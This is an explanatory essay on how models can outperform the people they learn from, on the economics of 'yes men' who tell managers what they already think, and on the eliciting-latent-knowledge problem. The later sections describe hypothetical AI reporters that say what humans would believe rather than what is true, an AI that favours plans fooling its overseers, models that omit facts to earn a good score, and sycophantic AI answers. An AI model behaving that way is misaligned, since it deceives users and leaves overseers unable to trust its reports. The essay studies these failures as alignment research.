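In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform everyone it learns from. To study these, they built a network of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about it. They trained language models on the paragraphs and had the models complete sentences about the facts.

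They call the process at work in the chess experiment denoising. In their own test of it, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. With 100 such experts, a model that always gave its likeliest answer was right more than 80% of the time. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, it was right only about as often as a single expert.

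Selection relies on experts writing more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. Each is right half the time overall. If the lawyer writes 95% of the text about law and the doctor writes 95% of the text about medicine, a model that samples from their text will be right 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time in both subjects. It beats both experts overall, even without a low temperature, because the more accurate expert writes most of the text on each subject. Abreu and colleagues prove that with two experts, a sampling model can beat both only if each tends to write more on the questions where they are the more accurate. In their simulations, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept mostly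 to their own subjects.

In generalization, a model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. One expert might know which country a person comes from, and another might know that country's capital. When asked for the capital of the person's country, the models answered correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When they wrote out the intermediate step, they were right more than 60% of the time. The experts in this experiment wrote no false statements. If they had all been wrong about the person's country, the models would probably have named the wrong capital too.

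### When the experts share a misconception

Denoising works only if people make different mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 experts, 20 know a certain fact. If 25 of the other 80 share the same false belief about it, the false answer is the most common, by 25 to 20. A model that always gives the most likely answer, the setting that improved the chess players' moves, will then be wrong every time, as with the misleading physics statements.

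Adding more experts of the same kind doesn't help. If 60% of people hold a misconception on a yes/no question, a randomly chosen person will be wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 randomly chosen people will be wrong about 98% of the time. A larger group gives the popular answer more reliably because its answer depends less on chance.

Selection can solve this problem if the people who know better do most of the writing. Suppose 90% of people hold a misconception, but each of the other 10% writes 20 times as much about the subject. True statements will then outnumber false ones by 200 to 90, and a model that imitates the text will usually be right. Abreu and colleagues suggest selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions. However, the false beliefs in their simulation appear to have been random substitutions, which are easier to overcome than a single popular error. Selection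 helps little on subjects where people who are wrong write as much as people who are right.

Questions about popular misconceptions are a natural test of this. In 2022 Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to bring out "imitative falsehoods", false answers that models give because people often give them. One of the questions is why chameleons change colour. According to the answer key, they do it to regulate their temperature or protect their territory, but the question alone is enough to predict that many people would say they do it to blend into any background.

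Lin and colleagues found that larger models tended to be less truthful, as one would expect if better imitators learn more of people's false beliefs. But in *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer open models and found that larger ones were generally more truthful than smaller ones from the same family. An AI judge rated 84% of the English answers from the best model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, as truthful, and human graders rated 73% of a sample of 100 as truthful. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's best, so the figures may overstate how often current models repeat misconceptions.

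The models did worse in Basque, which has much less training text. When the researchers asked in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, all the models said that you get two earthworms.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues suggest that the newer models' additional training may explain why size now helps. After training a model to imitate text, developers train it further to give helpful and accurate answers. The human graders found that Meta's Llama 3 70B answered 36% of the English sample truthfully after the first stage and 67% after both. Training on something other than imitation therefore seems to remove many of the misconceptions that imitation leaves in place. It can't be the whole explanation, because larger models were also more truthful among those that had been through only the first stage. Larger models may be better at recognising which kinds of text come from people who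 know the subject, and so benefit more from selection.

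## The economics of yes men

A yes man is a worker who reports what his manager already thinks. Prendergast (1993) argues in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that a firm can create yes men without wanting them, just by paying workers to make an effort.

Suppose a manager needs to know what a new product will cost to make. She has a rough estimate of her own and asks a worker to investigate the cost. The harder he works, the more accurate his figure will be, but she can't see how hard he works, and nobody will learn the true cost until long after she has paid him. If he gets a fixed wage, he has no financial reason to try.

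The principal can compare the worker's figure only with her own estimate. Both depend on the true cost, so a careful worker will usually come closer to her estimate than a careless one. She can therefore encourage effort by paying him more the closer his figure is to hers, which means scoring him on agreement.

In Prendergast's model, a worker is paid more when his report is closer to his manager's estimate. He can get closer by working to learn the truth, but also by working out what she thinks. He has some information about both. As Prat (2002) summarises the result in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, the worker uses his information about her estimate to shift his report towards it, which reduces efficiency. This happens even if the manager doesn't enjoy flattery, because the pay that gets him to work also gives him an incentive to conform.

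### A numerical version

Let t be the true cost. The worker's evidence s and the manager's estimate m each equal t plus random noise with a variance of 1. The worker also has an impression x of the manager's estimate, perhaps from her remarks in meetings, and x equals m plus noise with a variance of 1. The three noises are independent, and nobody knows anything else about the cost.

To estimate the cost, he should weight each piece of evidence by one divided by its variance. His own signal, s, has a variance of 1. His impression of her opinion, x, has a variance of 2, because it contains both her error and his misreading of her. So s should get twice the weight of x, and his best estimate is (2s + x)/3.

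To guess what she thinks, he should swap the weights, which cuts the weight on his own signal s from two thirds to one third. His impression x differs from m by noise with a variance of 1, while s differs from m by his error and hers, with a total variance of 2. His best guess of her estimate is therefore (s + 2x)/3. If she penalises him by the square of the gap between their figures, reporting this guess minimises his expected penalty.

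If an agent's evidence points to £130,000 and he thinks the principal has £100,000 in mind, his honest estimate is £120,000, but he earns more on average by reporting £110,000.

An honest worker also moves his estimate some way towards his manager's, because her opinion is evidence, so agreement alone doesn't make someone a yes man. The problem is that a yes man moves £10,000 further than that evidence justifies.

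The table shows how three possible reports perform on average. The last column assumes the manager knows which kind of report she is getting and combines it with her own estimate as well as she can. Without any report, her squared error would be 1.

| The worker reports | Squared error of the report | Squared gap from the manager's estimate | Manager's squared error after using the report |
|---|---|---|---|
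| His own signal, s | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| His best estimate of the cost, (2s + x)/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.56 |
| His best guess of her estimate, (s + 2x)/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The worker earns the least by reporting his raw signal, even though that report would help the principal most. It is the only report that doesn't include any of her own opinion, so it adds the most to the information she already has.

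She can't correct for his conformity by working back from his report to s, because she would need to know x, his private impression of her, and she can only guess at it. A manager who didn't realise that he was conforming would be worse off still, because she would take the close match between their figures as confirmation that she was right. His report typically differs from her figure by about £8,000, whereas two independent figures would typically differ by about £14,000.

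### Why the firm may prefer weaker pay

Knowing the manager's opinion also gives the worker less reason to work hard. Suppose his signal has a variance of 4 if he is lazy and 1 if he works hard. If he has no idea what she thinks, hard work cuts his expected squared gap from 5 to 2. If he has the impression x, hard work cuts the gap only from 0.83 to 0.67, because he can get close to her estimate without much evidence of his own. The benefit of hard work falls from 3 to about 0.17, so she would have to pay 18 times as much for each unit of closeness to give him the same incentive. If he knew her estimate exactly, he could copy it, and no bonus of this kind would make him work hard.

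A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to work hard, but also no reason to slant his report. Prendergast finds that firms may do best to give up incentive pay for this reason. In the example, a lazy worker who honestly reports his signal leaves the manager with a squared error of 0.80, while a hard-working yes man leaves her with 0.83. She is slightly better off with the lazy worker, even before counting the cost of the bonus. If the lazy worker's signal were noisier, with a variance above 5 instead of 4, she would be better off with the yes man.

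The example is too simple in one respect, because any bonus, however small, produces the same slant. A real worker who dislikes lying might resist a small bonus and give in to a large one, and the firm could then choose something between a fixed wage and strong incentives.

Prendergast also concludes that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. This may be because the worker's evidence counts for less when he conforms. The manager would give his raw signal half the weight in her final estimate, but with the conforming report his own evidence gets one sixth, and the rest comes from her estimate or his impression of it. Handing the decision over to him wouldn't help either, because if she accepted the conforming report as it stood, her squared error would be 1, the same as if she had never asked him.

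### Contracts that restore honesty

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) argue that the best contracts, which they call integrity contracts, avoid the trade-off between effort and honesty. Under these contracts, they argue, the worker works hard and reports truthfully, and the firm gets the best possible outcome.

In the numerical example, a simple contract of this kind has the manager ask for two numbers, the worker's signal s and his impression x of her estimate m. She calculates (s + 2x)/3 herself and pays him according to how close the result is to m. If he reports both numbers truthfully, the result is the best guess of m he could have made, so he can't gain by lying. He has as much reason to work hard as before, but she now learns s, and her squared error falls from 0.83 to 0.50.

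The contract works because the worker no longer has to use one number to report both his evidence and what he thinks the manager believes, but it has weaknesses. If he overstated s by 2 and understated x by 1, his pay would be the same, so he has no reason to lie but also no reason to tell the truth. The manager has to know how accurate each source of information is to choose the right weights. The worker also has to be willing to tell her, "I think you believe the cost is £100,000, and my evidence suggests £130,000." If he expects her to remember this at promotion time, he may keep it to himself.

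A different reply is that competition solves the problem. *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (*Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics*, 2001) argues that firms that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the serious problem is in government, where no market corrects it. Profits give a firm some feedback on its estimates, but they arrive late and depend on so many decisions that they may reveal little about whether one worker's report was honest. A rival that also can't observe the truth has the same problem, so it won't necessarily drive the first firm out of business. Competition would favour a firm that found a workable integrity contract, if one exists.

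### Conforming to keep a job or win a promotion

Workers also care what their employers think of their ability, and this can lead them to conform even without a bonus for agreement. Prat studies an expert, such as a fund manager, who wants to keep his job and whose client doesn't know how good he is. The client sees the results of his decision, and Prat asks whether she should also see the decision itself.

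Suppose mediocre fund managers never find evidence for an unusual investment, while good ones sometimes do, though they can be mistaken. If all managers followed their evidence and clients could see what they bought, an unusual purchase would be a sign of a good manager even if it lost money. Every manager would then want to make one regardless of his evidence, and the purchase would no longer show who was good. Prat proves that when one kind of evidence is a much stronger sign of talent than another, and the client sees the decision, experts disregard their evidence and all act alike. The client gets worse decisions and can't tell which experts to keep. If the client saw only the returns, an expert would do best by choosing the option most likely to succeed.

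Here the expert conforms to what other experts do, not to the client's own opinion, so this isn't quite the yes man problem. But Prat also finds that letting the client see the decision becomes more attractive as she becomes more likely to see the result. An expert who pretends to have unusual evidence is more likely to fail, and the pretence hurts him more when she can see the failure. A manager who can check a report only against her own opinion doesn't have that protection.

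Promotions can produce yes men too. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2007), employees compete for promotion by making investment decisions. They agree too much with their supervisor's preconceptions when her opinion is strong and little information arrives later to show who was right. Nyman and Cummins suggest several responses:

- a bigger pay rise for the winner
- comparing employees who do similar tasks, so that their information is more closely related
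- a committee in place of a single supervisor
- individual contracts in place of the competition

The first of these is the opposite of giving up incentive pay, so a remedy for one pay scheme may be wrong for another. A committee reduces the importance of one supervisor's opinion, but it would help much less if all its members shared the same preconceptions, as Goldberg's psychologists mostly did.

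Some workers have a reason to disagree. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu consider a person who receives an instruction that conflicts with his own evidence. The instruction contains information, so he has a reason to follow it. But if only he knows how accurate his evidence is, he may defy the instruction to make others think his evidence is good. Defiance can then be a real signal of ability, but it can also be a distortion, since someone who disagrees to look clever is no more honest than someone who agrees to get a bonus. A manager who rewarded disagreement for its own sake would get more of it both from people with good evidence and from people who only want to look clever.

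Conformity can arise even when nobody rewards agreement or doubts the agent's ability. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company whose AI system answers a user's questions. The user checks an answer more carefully when it surprises her. She is therefore more likely to miss a mistake that confirms her beliefs, which gives the company a reason to make the system's answers lean towards those beliefs. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) had explained conformity through reputation, because people take a report that fits their expectations as a sign that its source is good. In the newer model, the user knows the company's policy, so the uneven checking alone produces the conformity.

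### Paying people to match each other

A firm with several workers can compare them with one another instead of with the manager. Computer scientists call this output agreement. The best-known example is the ESP Game, in which two players type words to describe the same image and score points when their words match. Each player is the other's principal, because each is scored against the other's answers. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) reports that the game produced labels for more than 100 million images.

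A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because her partner might not know what a woodcock is. Waggoner and Chen prove that players can always settle on answers based on their common knowledge, meaning what they both know, both know that they both know, and so on. Neither can then gain by giving a different answer. If both can tell dogs from other animals but only one can recognise a dachshund, the safe answer is "dog" rather than "dachshund".

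So the game can lose the better-informed player's information even when nobody has made a mistake. It can also go wrong in a more surprising way, which Waggoner and Chen show with an abstract example that is easier to follow with mushrooms. Suppose 40% of the mushrooms in a wood are brown and harmless, 35% are brown and poisonous, and 25% are red and poisonous. For each mushroom, Ann sees the result of a chemical test for the poison, and Ben sees a photograph. Each knows what kind of evidence the other has. They win a prize if they give the same answer when asked whether the mushroom is poisonous.

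If Ben answers honestly, he says "poisonous" when he sees a red mushroom. When he sees a brown one, there is a 53% chance that it is harmless, so he says "harmless".

Ann works out that when her test finds poison, there is a 58% chance that the mushroom is brown and that Ben will say "harmless", so she does best to say "harmless" too. She also says "harmless" when the test finds no poison, so her answer no longer depends on the test.

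Ben works this out too, and he also says "harmless" every time. When the mushroom is red, both know it is poisonous, but both say it is harmless.

The two players agree every time and are wrong 60% of the time. If they had both always said "poisonous", they would have won just as many prizes and been right 60% of the time, but reasoning from honest answers leads them to the worse outcome. This doesn't happen with every question. Waggoner and Chen prove that the same kind of reasoning always leads to the common-knowledge answer when the players have to report an average and the penalty is the squared difference between their answers.

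Players can also agree in advance to type the same word for every image. The ESP Game makes this harder by banning some words and pairing players at random, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). Waggoner and Chen show that when nobody can check the answers, no payment scheme can guarantee that it elicits more than common knowledge without some assumption about what the players know. Other schemes also allow outcomes in which the answers contain no information.

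Under suitable assumptions, rewarding players for matching each other can lead them to answer honestly. For a question with two answers, *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the condition that each player, whatever she sees, thinks the other probably saw the same. Ann doesn't meet this condition, because when her test finds poison, she thinks Ben probably saw a brown mushroom. People who overestimate how many others share their opinions, a bias known as the false-consensus effect, may meet it by mistake. They answer honestly because it doesn't occur to them that the other player might disagree.

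### An experiment with students

*Ingratiation* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2014) tested whether people change their stated opinions to please someone who controls their pay. At the start, each of 500 students in Lyon rated a painting, a piece of reggae music and two political proposals (a carbon tax and legal status for illegal immigrants) on a scale from 1 to 100.

The students then played in groups of four. Three answered general knowledge questions, and the fourth, the evaluator, gave 10 points to one of them and 5 to each of the others. The evaluator received a fixed 12 points, so had no financial reason to favour anybody. Before the evaluator decided, the three learned the evaluator's rating on one topic and could privately change their own. The evaluator could look at their quiz scores and final ratings, and knew they might have changed the ratings.

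When their opinions differed from the evaluator's, students moved closer 57% of the time. Some might have done so without a reward, because they like to fit in or weren't sure what they thought. So in another version, a random draw instead of the evaluator decided who got the 10 points. Students then moved closer only 32% of the time. The difference of 25 percentage points is the best measure of how much they conformed for the money. Most didn't conform completely. Even when the evaluator awarded the points, only 11% of the ratings ended up exactly the same as the evaluator's.

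Agreeing with the evaluator helped students, though less when evaluators had a reason to suspect conformity. When students couldn't change their ratings, having the opinion closest to the evaluator's raised a student's chance of getting the 10 points by about 22 percentage points. When they could, it raised the chance by about 10 percentage points. Having the best quiz score raised the chance by more than 30 percentage points in both versions.

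Robin and colleagues also tried some remedies. Students conformed less when they lost a point for changing a rating. Paying evaluators more when the three students did well on the quiz made them care more about ability, but it didn't stop the students from conforming or the evaluators from favouring people who agreed with them.

This is good evidence that people adjust their stated opinions for money, but it isn't a direct test of Prendergast's model. The students had no private evidence about a fact, so their conformity didn't make anyone's estimate worse. They also learned the evaluator's exact opinion without effort, while a worker usually has to guess it. A closer test would give people evidence about a question with a right answer and measure how much less weight they give that evidence when their pay depends on agreement.

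### Hiding the manager's opinion

If the trouble comes from the worker knowing the manager's opinion, she could hide that opinion from him. In the numerical example, let v be the variance of the noise in his impression of her estimate. The report that pays him best puts a weight of v/(v + 2) on his own evidence. This weight is one third when v is 1 and 80% when v is 8, and it approaches 100% as v grows. When he has no idea what she thinks, his best guess of her estimate is his own signal, which is also the report that helps her most.

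*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, draws the same lesson. A boss in this position should hide her opinion until the last possible moment and keep employees from comparing their estimates, except where teamwork requires it. But the post points out that real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that they may do so to show dominance, or because they have bosses too. If a senior executive judges a manager partly by whether her staff agree with her, the manager gains by telling them what to say.

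Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, study supervisors who favour certain workers. The obvious remedy, having someone more senior monitor the supervisors' decisions, can turn the supervisors into yes men. Prendergast and Topel argue that firms will often prefer indirect remedies, such as making pay less sensitive to performance and using bureaucratic rules to allocate rewards.

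*Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) studies a worker who gains only if the manager's final estimate is close to the truth, so he has no reason to flatter her. She may still want to hide what she knows, because once he has her information, his own effort makes less difference to the result and he may do less. But if she hides it, he may have to rediscover things she already knows. She should share it when it makes his work sufficiently easier.

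If a manager tends to hide what she knows, the worker will suspect she knows something even when she truthfully says she doesn't, and he will hold back some effort. De Bettignies and Zabojnik show that she would share information more often if she could commit to a policy in advance. They mention "open book" management, in which a firm shows employees its detailed accounts, as one way to commit.

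Timing may matter even for workers who mean to be honest. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, Wilks (2002) ran an experiment in which auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. He tested whether those who heard the partner's view earlier would agree with it more because they distorted the evidence as they evaluated it. According to a later thesis, *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion*, the finding was that auditors unknowingly lean towards their supervisor's view when they process evidence. An integrity contract wouldn't fix this, because an auditor can't truthfully report evidence that he has already misread. The partner would have to withhold his view until the auditor had finished evaluating the evidence.

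A manager who keeps each estimate secret can still reveal her biases, because a worker who watches enough of her later decisions will learn which way she tends to be wrong. Similarly, an assistant examiner never sees the agreed mark for a seed script in advance, but she may know her senior well enough to predict it.

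## The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge

A manager can withhold her opinion until a worker has reported, but this works less well with an AI model that has learned to predict what people think. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how supervisors could train a model to truthfully share information that it has and they lack. They call this knowledge "latent" because the model uses it internally without stating it. The obvious method is to train the model to match people's answers to questions they can answer. But a model could do well at this by predicting what people would think, and it would then also give their answers to questions they get wrong.

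### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. A camera shows the room, and the building has many devices that can stop a thief. People can't work out how to combine them, so they leave that to an AI.

The main part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a plan (a possible sequence of actions) and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for plans that lead to footage they would like. People have to rely on the footage because many plans are too complicated for them to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can look as good to them as one that stops the thief.

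If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has left with it, its computation must somehow represent the tampering with the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

To train the reporter, people answer questions about situations simple enough for them to follow, and the reporter scores higher the more closely its answers match theirs. The score therefore measures agreement, and these people are the principal. The hope is that the reporter will also answer truthfully about situations that people can't follow.

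Two different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor represents the world as a list of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the plan and the footage from the predictor, predicts what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that answer.

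| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes it | A diamond | No | Yes |

The direct translator follows a truthful policy and the human simulator follows a principal-predicting one. They differ only in the last row, the case the owners built the reporter for. If the owners used a human simulator to choose between plans, the AI would again favour plans that fool people.

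### Mistaken labels and ties

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce the human simulator. Only one depends on the agreement score, though people often conflate the two.

The familiar argument is that mistaken labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 situations, and in 100 of them they wrongly answer "yes" because a reflection on the lens makes an empty pedestal look occupied. The direct translator answers "no" in those 100 and matches 9,900 labels. The human simulator predicts how people interpret footage, so it matches all 10,000 and has a lower training loss, the penalty that training is designed to minimise. In general, if people make k predictable mistakes in n labels, the direct translator fails to match k/n of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches them all.

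The argument from a tie assumes that people label all 10,000 situations correctly. Both reporters then match every label and have the same loss, so the one that training produces depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to arrive at some solutions over others that fit the examples equally well. For instance, training may favour simpler solutions, or ones built from parts the model already has.

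An outcome score, which would replace people's answers with the truth, would produce the same tie because the two are identical on these questions. People can answer every training question correctly, but the reporter's real job is to answer questions that they can't. Better labels for the same situations would therefore remove the reward for copying mistakes, but they would not assure the developers of getting a direct translator.

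Christiano and colleagues write that training would prefer the human simulator if people ever made a mistake in labeling the data. This is true of predictable mistakes but not of random slips, which neither reporter can foresee. In their appendix on data errors, they refer more carefully to "systematic error".

Even predictable mistakes don't necessarily produce a full human simulator. A hybrid reporter could translate directly except when it detects a reflection on the lens, and answer "yes" in those cases. It would also match all 10,000 labels, but it would still answer correctly when the camera had been hacked. The mistaken labels make the pure direct translator score lower than both the hybrid and the human simulator, but those two tie, so inductive bias again determines which one training produces. If people make many different kinds of mistake, the hybrid needs a long list of exceptions,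 and a general model of how people think may be simpler.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Yudkowsky had described much the same problem in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, someone wants to teach an AI what a strawberry is. User1 places objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The button presses are the labels. They end a causal chain that runs from the strawberry farm to the pedestal, then to what User2 sees, what she believes and what her hand does.

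Yudkowsky argues that concepts from later in this chain fit the labels better. "Things that make User2 think of a strawberry" covers the real strawberries and any convincing fakes in the training examples. "Things that cause a button press" fits even better, because it also covers accidental labels. If User2 slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, an AI that sees only the pedestal can't predict the mistake. An AI that can see the control room would fit the labels best by treating a banana peel on the floor as a sign that the next object counts as a strawberry.

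The AI can't settle the matter by experiment either. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether fakes count, User2 presses the button, which supports the wrong concept, and pressing the button itself would support a worse one. Yudkowsky also warns that the problem may appear late, because an AI that understands strawberries before it understands people might learn the intended concept at first and switch once it can model User2. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and suggests, for example, limiting how complicated the AI's concept of a strawberry can become.

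Christiano had also written about the problem before the SmartVault, using the terms "intended policy" and "instrumental policy". A model might watch recent video of people's lives, answer questions about what will happen next, and work out that someone is going to blackmail Alice. If it followed the intended policy, its answers would reveal the blackmail. The instrumental policy is to say whatever earns a good score, so the model would leave the blackmail out if its answers were scored against those of people who wouldn't have noticed it.

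The instrumental policy is therefore broader than the human simulator. It simulates the people who supply the answers when the score measures agreement with them, but under a different score it would exploit that score's weaknesses instead. Christiano had already given both arguments for expecting the instrumental policy: predictable errors in the training data would reward it, and a model that has to predict people anyway could reuse that ability to answer questions.

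Christiano and colleagues consider Yudkowsky's problem the same as theirs. They read him as mostly concerned with flawed labels and the AI's existing model of its overseer, whereas they focus on inductive bias. They describe this difference as a disagreement about which part to work on first.

### The margin of error

Christiano and colleagues set mistaken labels aside for most of their analysis. They think developers have several promising ways to reduce or tolerate these mistakes, including more forgiving scores. They also point out that training could produce the human simulator even with perfect labels.

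Their other reason is that a solution to the tie would also give some protection against mistakes. If training favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it should still favour it when a few are wrong. They call the amount of error a solution could tolerate the "margin of error".

Suppose training minimises the number of mismatches plus a penalty for complexity, and the direct translator's penalty is B lower than the human simulator's. If people make k predictable mistakes, the direct translator has k extra mismatches, so its total is lower as long as k is less than B. If B is 20, the direct translator has the lower total with 19 mistakes, and the human simulator does with 21. If the human simulator is simpler, B is negative, and the human simulator has the lower total even when k is zero.

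B might be small compared with the number of mistakes in real data. Christiano and colleagues say that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, developers could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, because the training set would then probably contain no errors. They think much lower rates, around one in a billion, may be achievable for questions on which people are confident and have help in spotting their own mistakes. Ordinary labels have far higher error rates. The annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study did not uphold about one in nine of their own explanations. Many of those errors may have been random slips, which wouldn't count against the direct translator, but the predictable errors would exceed a margin this small even if they were only a small fraction of the total.

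### Better-informed labellers

Another way to break the tie is to train on situations that would fool an ordinary observer, with labels from someone who knows what really happened. The human simulator would then get some answers wrong in training. Christiano and colleagues try three versions of this idea. Each defeats the previous human simulator, but each time they find a new one that simulates a better-informed human.

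The first strategy in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator supplies the labels, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to fake the picture. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer disagrees with the operator's label and gets a lower score.

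But a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would detect anything the operator could have planned, so it would match her labels as well as the direct translator does. The operator may occasionally fool the predictor too, but then both reporters get the answer wrong. The thorough observer still has only human knowledge, so if the AI later corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no human knows about, this reporter will report that nothing is wrong.

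The next proposal is to expand human knowledge. AI assistants could help people do science faster and on a larger scale than they could alone, until the operator understands the transistors as well. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but they object that explaining a predictor's knowledge to people might take far more computing power than training the predictor. Developers train a predictor by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each improve its predictions slightly, and nobody has to understand the result. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing power to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

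Christiano and colleagues want a method that costs only a little more than training the AI without safeguards, because developers might not use a more expensive one. Within that budget, the assistants may not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget allows would then match all the labels, but it would miss any tampering that can be detected only with the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

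The third proposal, imitative generalization, tries to close this gap. People would skip the slow work of science and adopt whatever picture of the world predicts the footage best. A computer would search through changes to their picture, learn what people would predict if they accepted each change, and keep the changes that led to the best predictions. The search could be as efficient as gradient descent, so people might end up with a picture as good as the predictor's.

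However, people might not be able to use the best picture of the world to answer the question, because it could be a vast set of equations in which nothing obviously corresponds to "diamond" or "thief". Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. They compare it to receiving the computer code of a simulation that contains our universe. People might eventually recognise themselves in the code and be confident that they had found the right match, but nobody has described a general procedure for doing so. Until people find the match, they can label only what they understand, and a reporter that simulates their best efforts will agree with those labels.

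The same pattern applies to any labeling procedure L. A reporter that reproduces L's answers matches every label, so no other reporter can score higher. Improving L reduces the number of situations in which this reporter is wrong, but it can't make the direct translator score higher than this reporter. The distinction would stop mattering only if L were right about everything, because the two reporters would then always give the same answer.

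These counterexamples show how each method could fail, but they don't estimate how likely failure is. Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a kind of game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" wins by describing any plausible case in which it fails. They want a method that works however the predictor thinks, because they fear that one that works only on today's systems could fail suddenly on more capable ones. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that such a method exists.

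### Trying to favour the direct translator

Since better labels can't give the direct translator a higher score, developers could instead penalise features of the human simulator, such as its complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. But these rules may get longer as predictors grow, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If a predictor represents the world as atoms, or as something stranger, the rule for finding "a person in the room" could be longer than a model of human thought.

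Another idea relies on the order of the predictor's computation, in which it predicts the theft before the final footage. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is, while a human simulator needs the predicted footage. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for using results from late in the computation.

This fails if the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute what is true. Suppose a thief first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once he has hacked the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but he may or may not take it. A reporter can then answer earlier than the direct translator if it says "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so.

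In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the SmartVault paper, invited the public to propose better solutions. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples published so far, even if the judges could think of a new one. The judges found new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, and most submissions explored approaches the organisation had already considered.

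One of the winning ideas was to require continuity. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. He takes one second to raise it on his first attempt, halving the time on each attempt after that. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames of the footage, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator abruptly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", although the world has hardly changed. Developers could penalise such jumps, but they would need a way to tell when the world has changed only slightly. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, a small change to the predictor, such as inserting the word "not", can greatly change what it represents.

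Another proposal was to develop the reporter along with the predictor. For a very simple predictor, translating directly may be easier than simulating people, so developers could start there and make the predictor more capable in small steps, in the hope that updating an honest reporter would always be easier than replacing it. The counterexample is a predictor that begins to use a second, quite different way of predicting alongside the first. The reporter might keep translating what the predictor learns in the old way and simulate people for the rest, so it would be honest about only some things.

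Several entrants wanted to train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judgments, hoping it would continue the series to the truth. It might instead learn to simulate a person who thinks a hundred times longer than any labeller but still misses some kinds of tampering. One refinement deliberately uses people's mistakes by labelling each judgment with how long the person thought. The reporter then has to reproduce the errors typical of each length of time, so simulating one very careful person no longer earns the best score. But it may just learn how the judgments depend on thinking time, and its answers for times that never occurred in training would be unreliable.

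Many people proposed giving the labellers AI assistants. Alignment Research Center staff replied that their concept of a human simulator already covers this. It includes a reporter that simulates people who use AI assistants to train better assistants, which help them further, and so on to the limit. Such a reporter might be too complicated for training to find, or it might be right about everything, but someone would have to show one or the other.

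### Models that are wrong when Bob asks

The SmartVault is a thought experiment, but Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a related question on real models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They asked whether researchers can still find the right answers inside a model when training rewards it for giving wrong ones.

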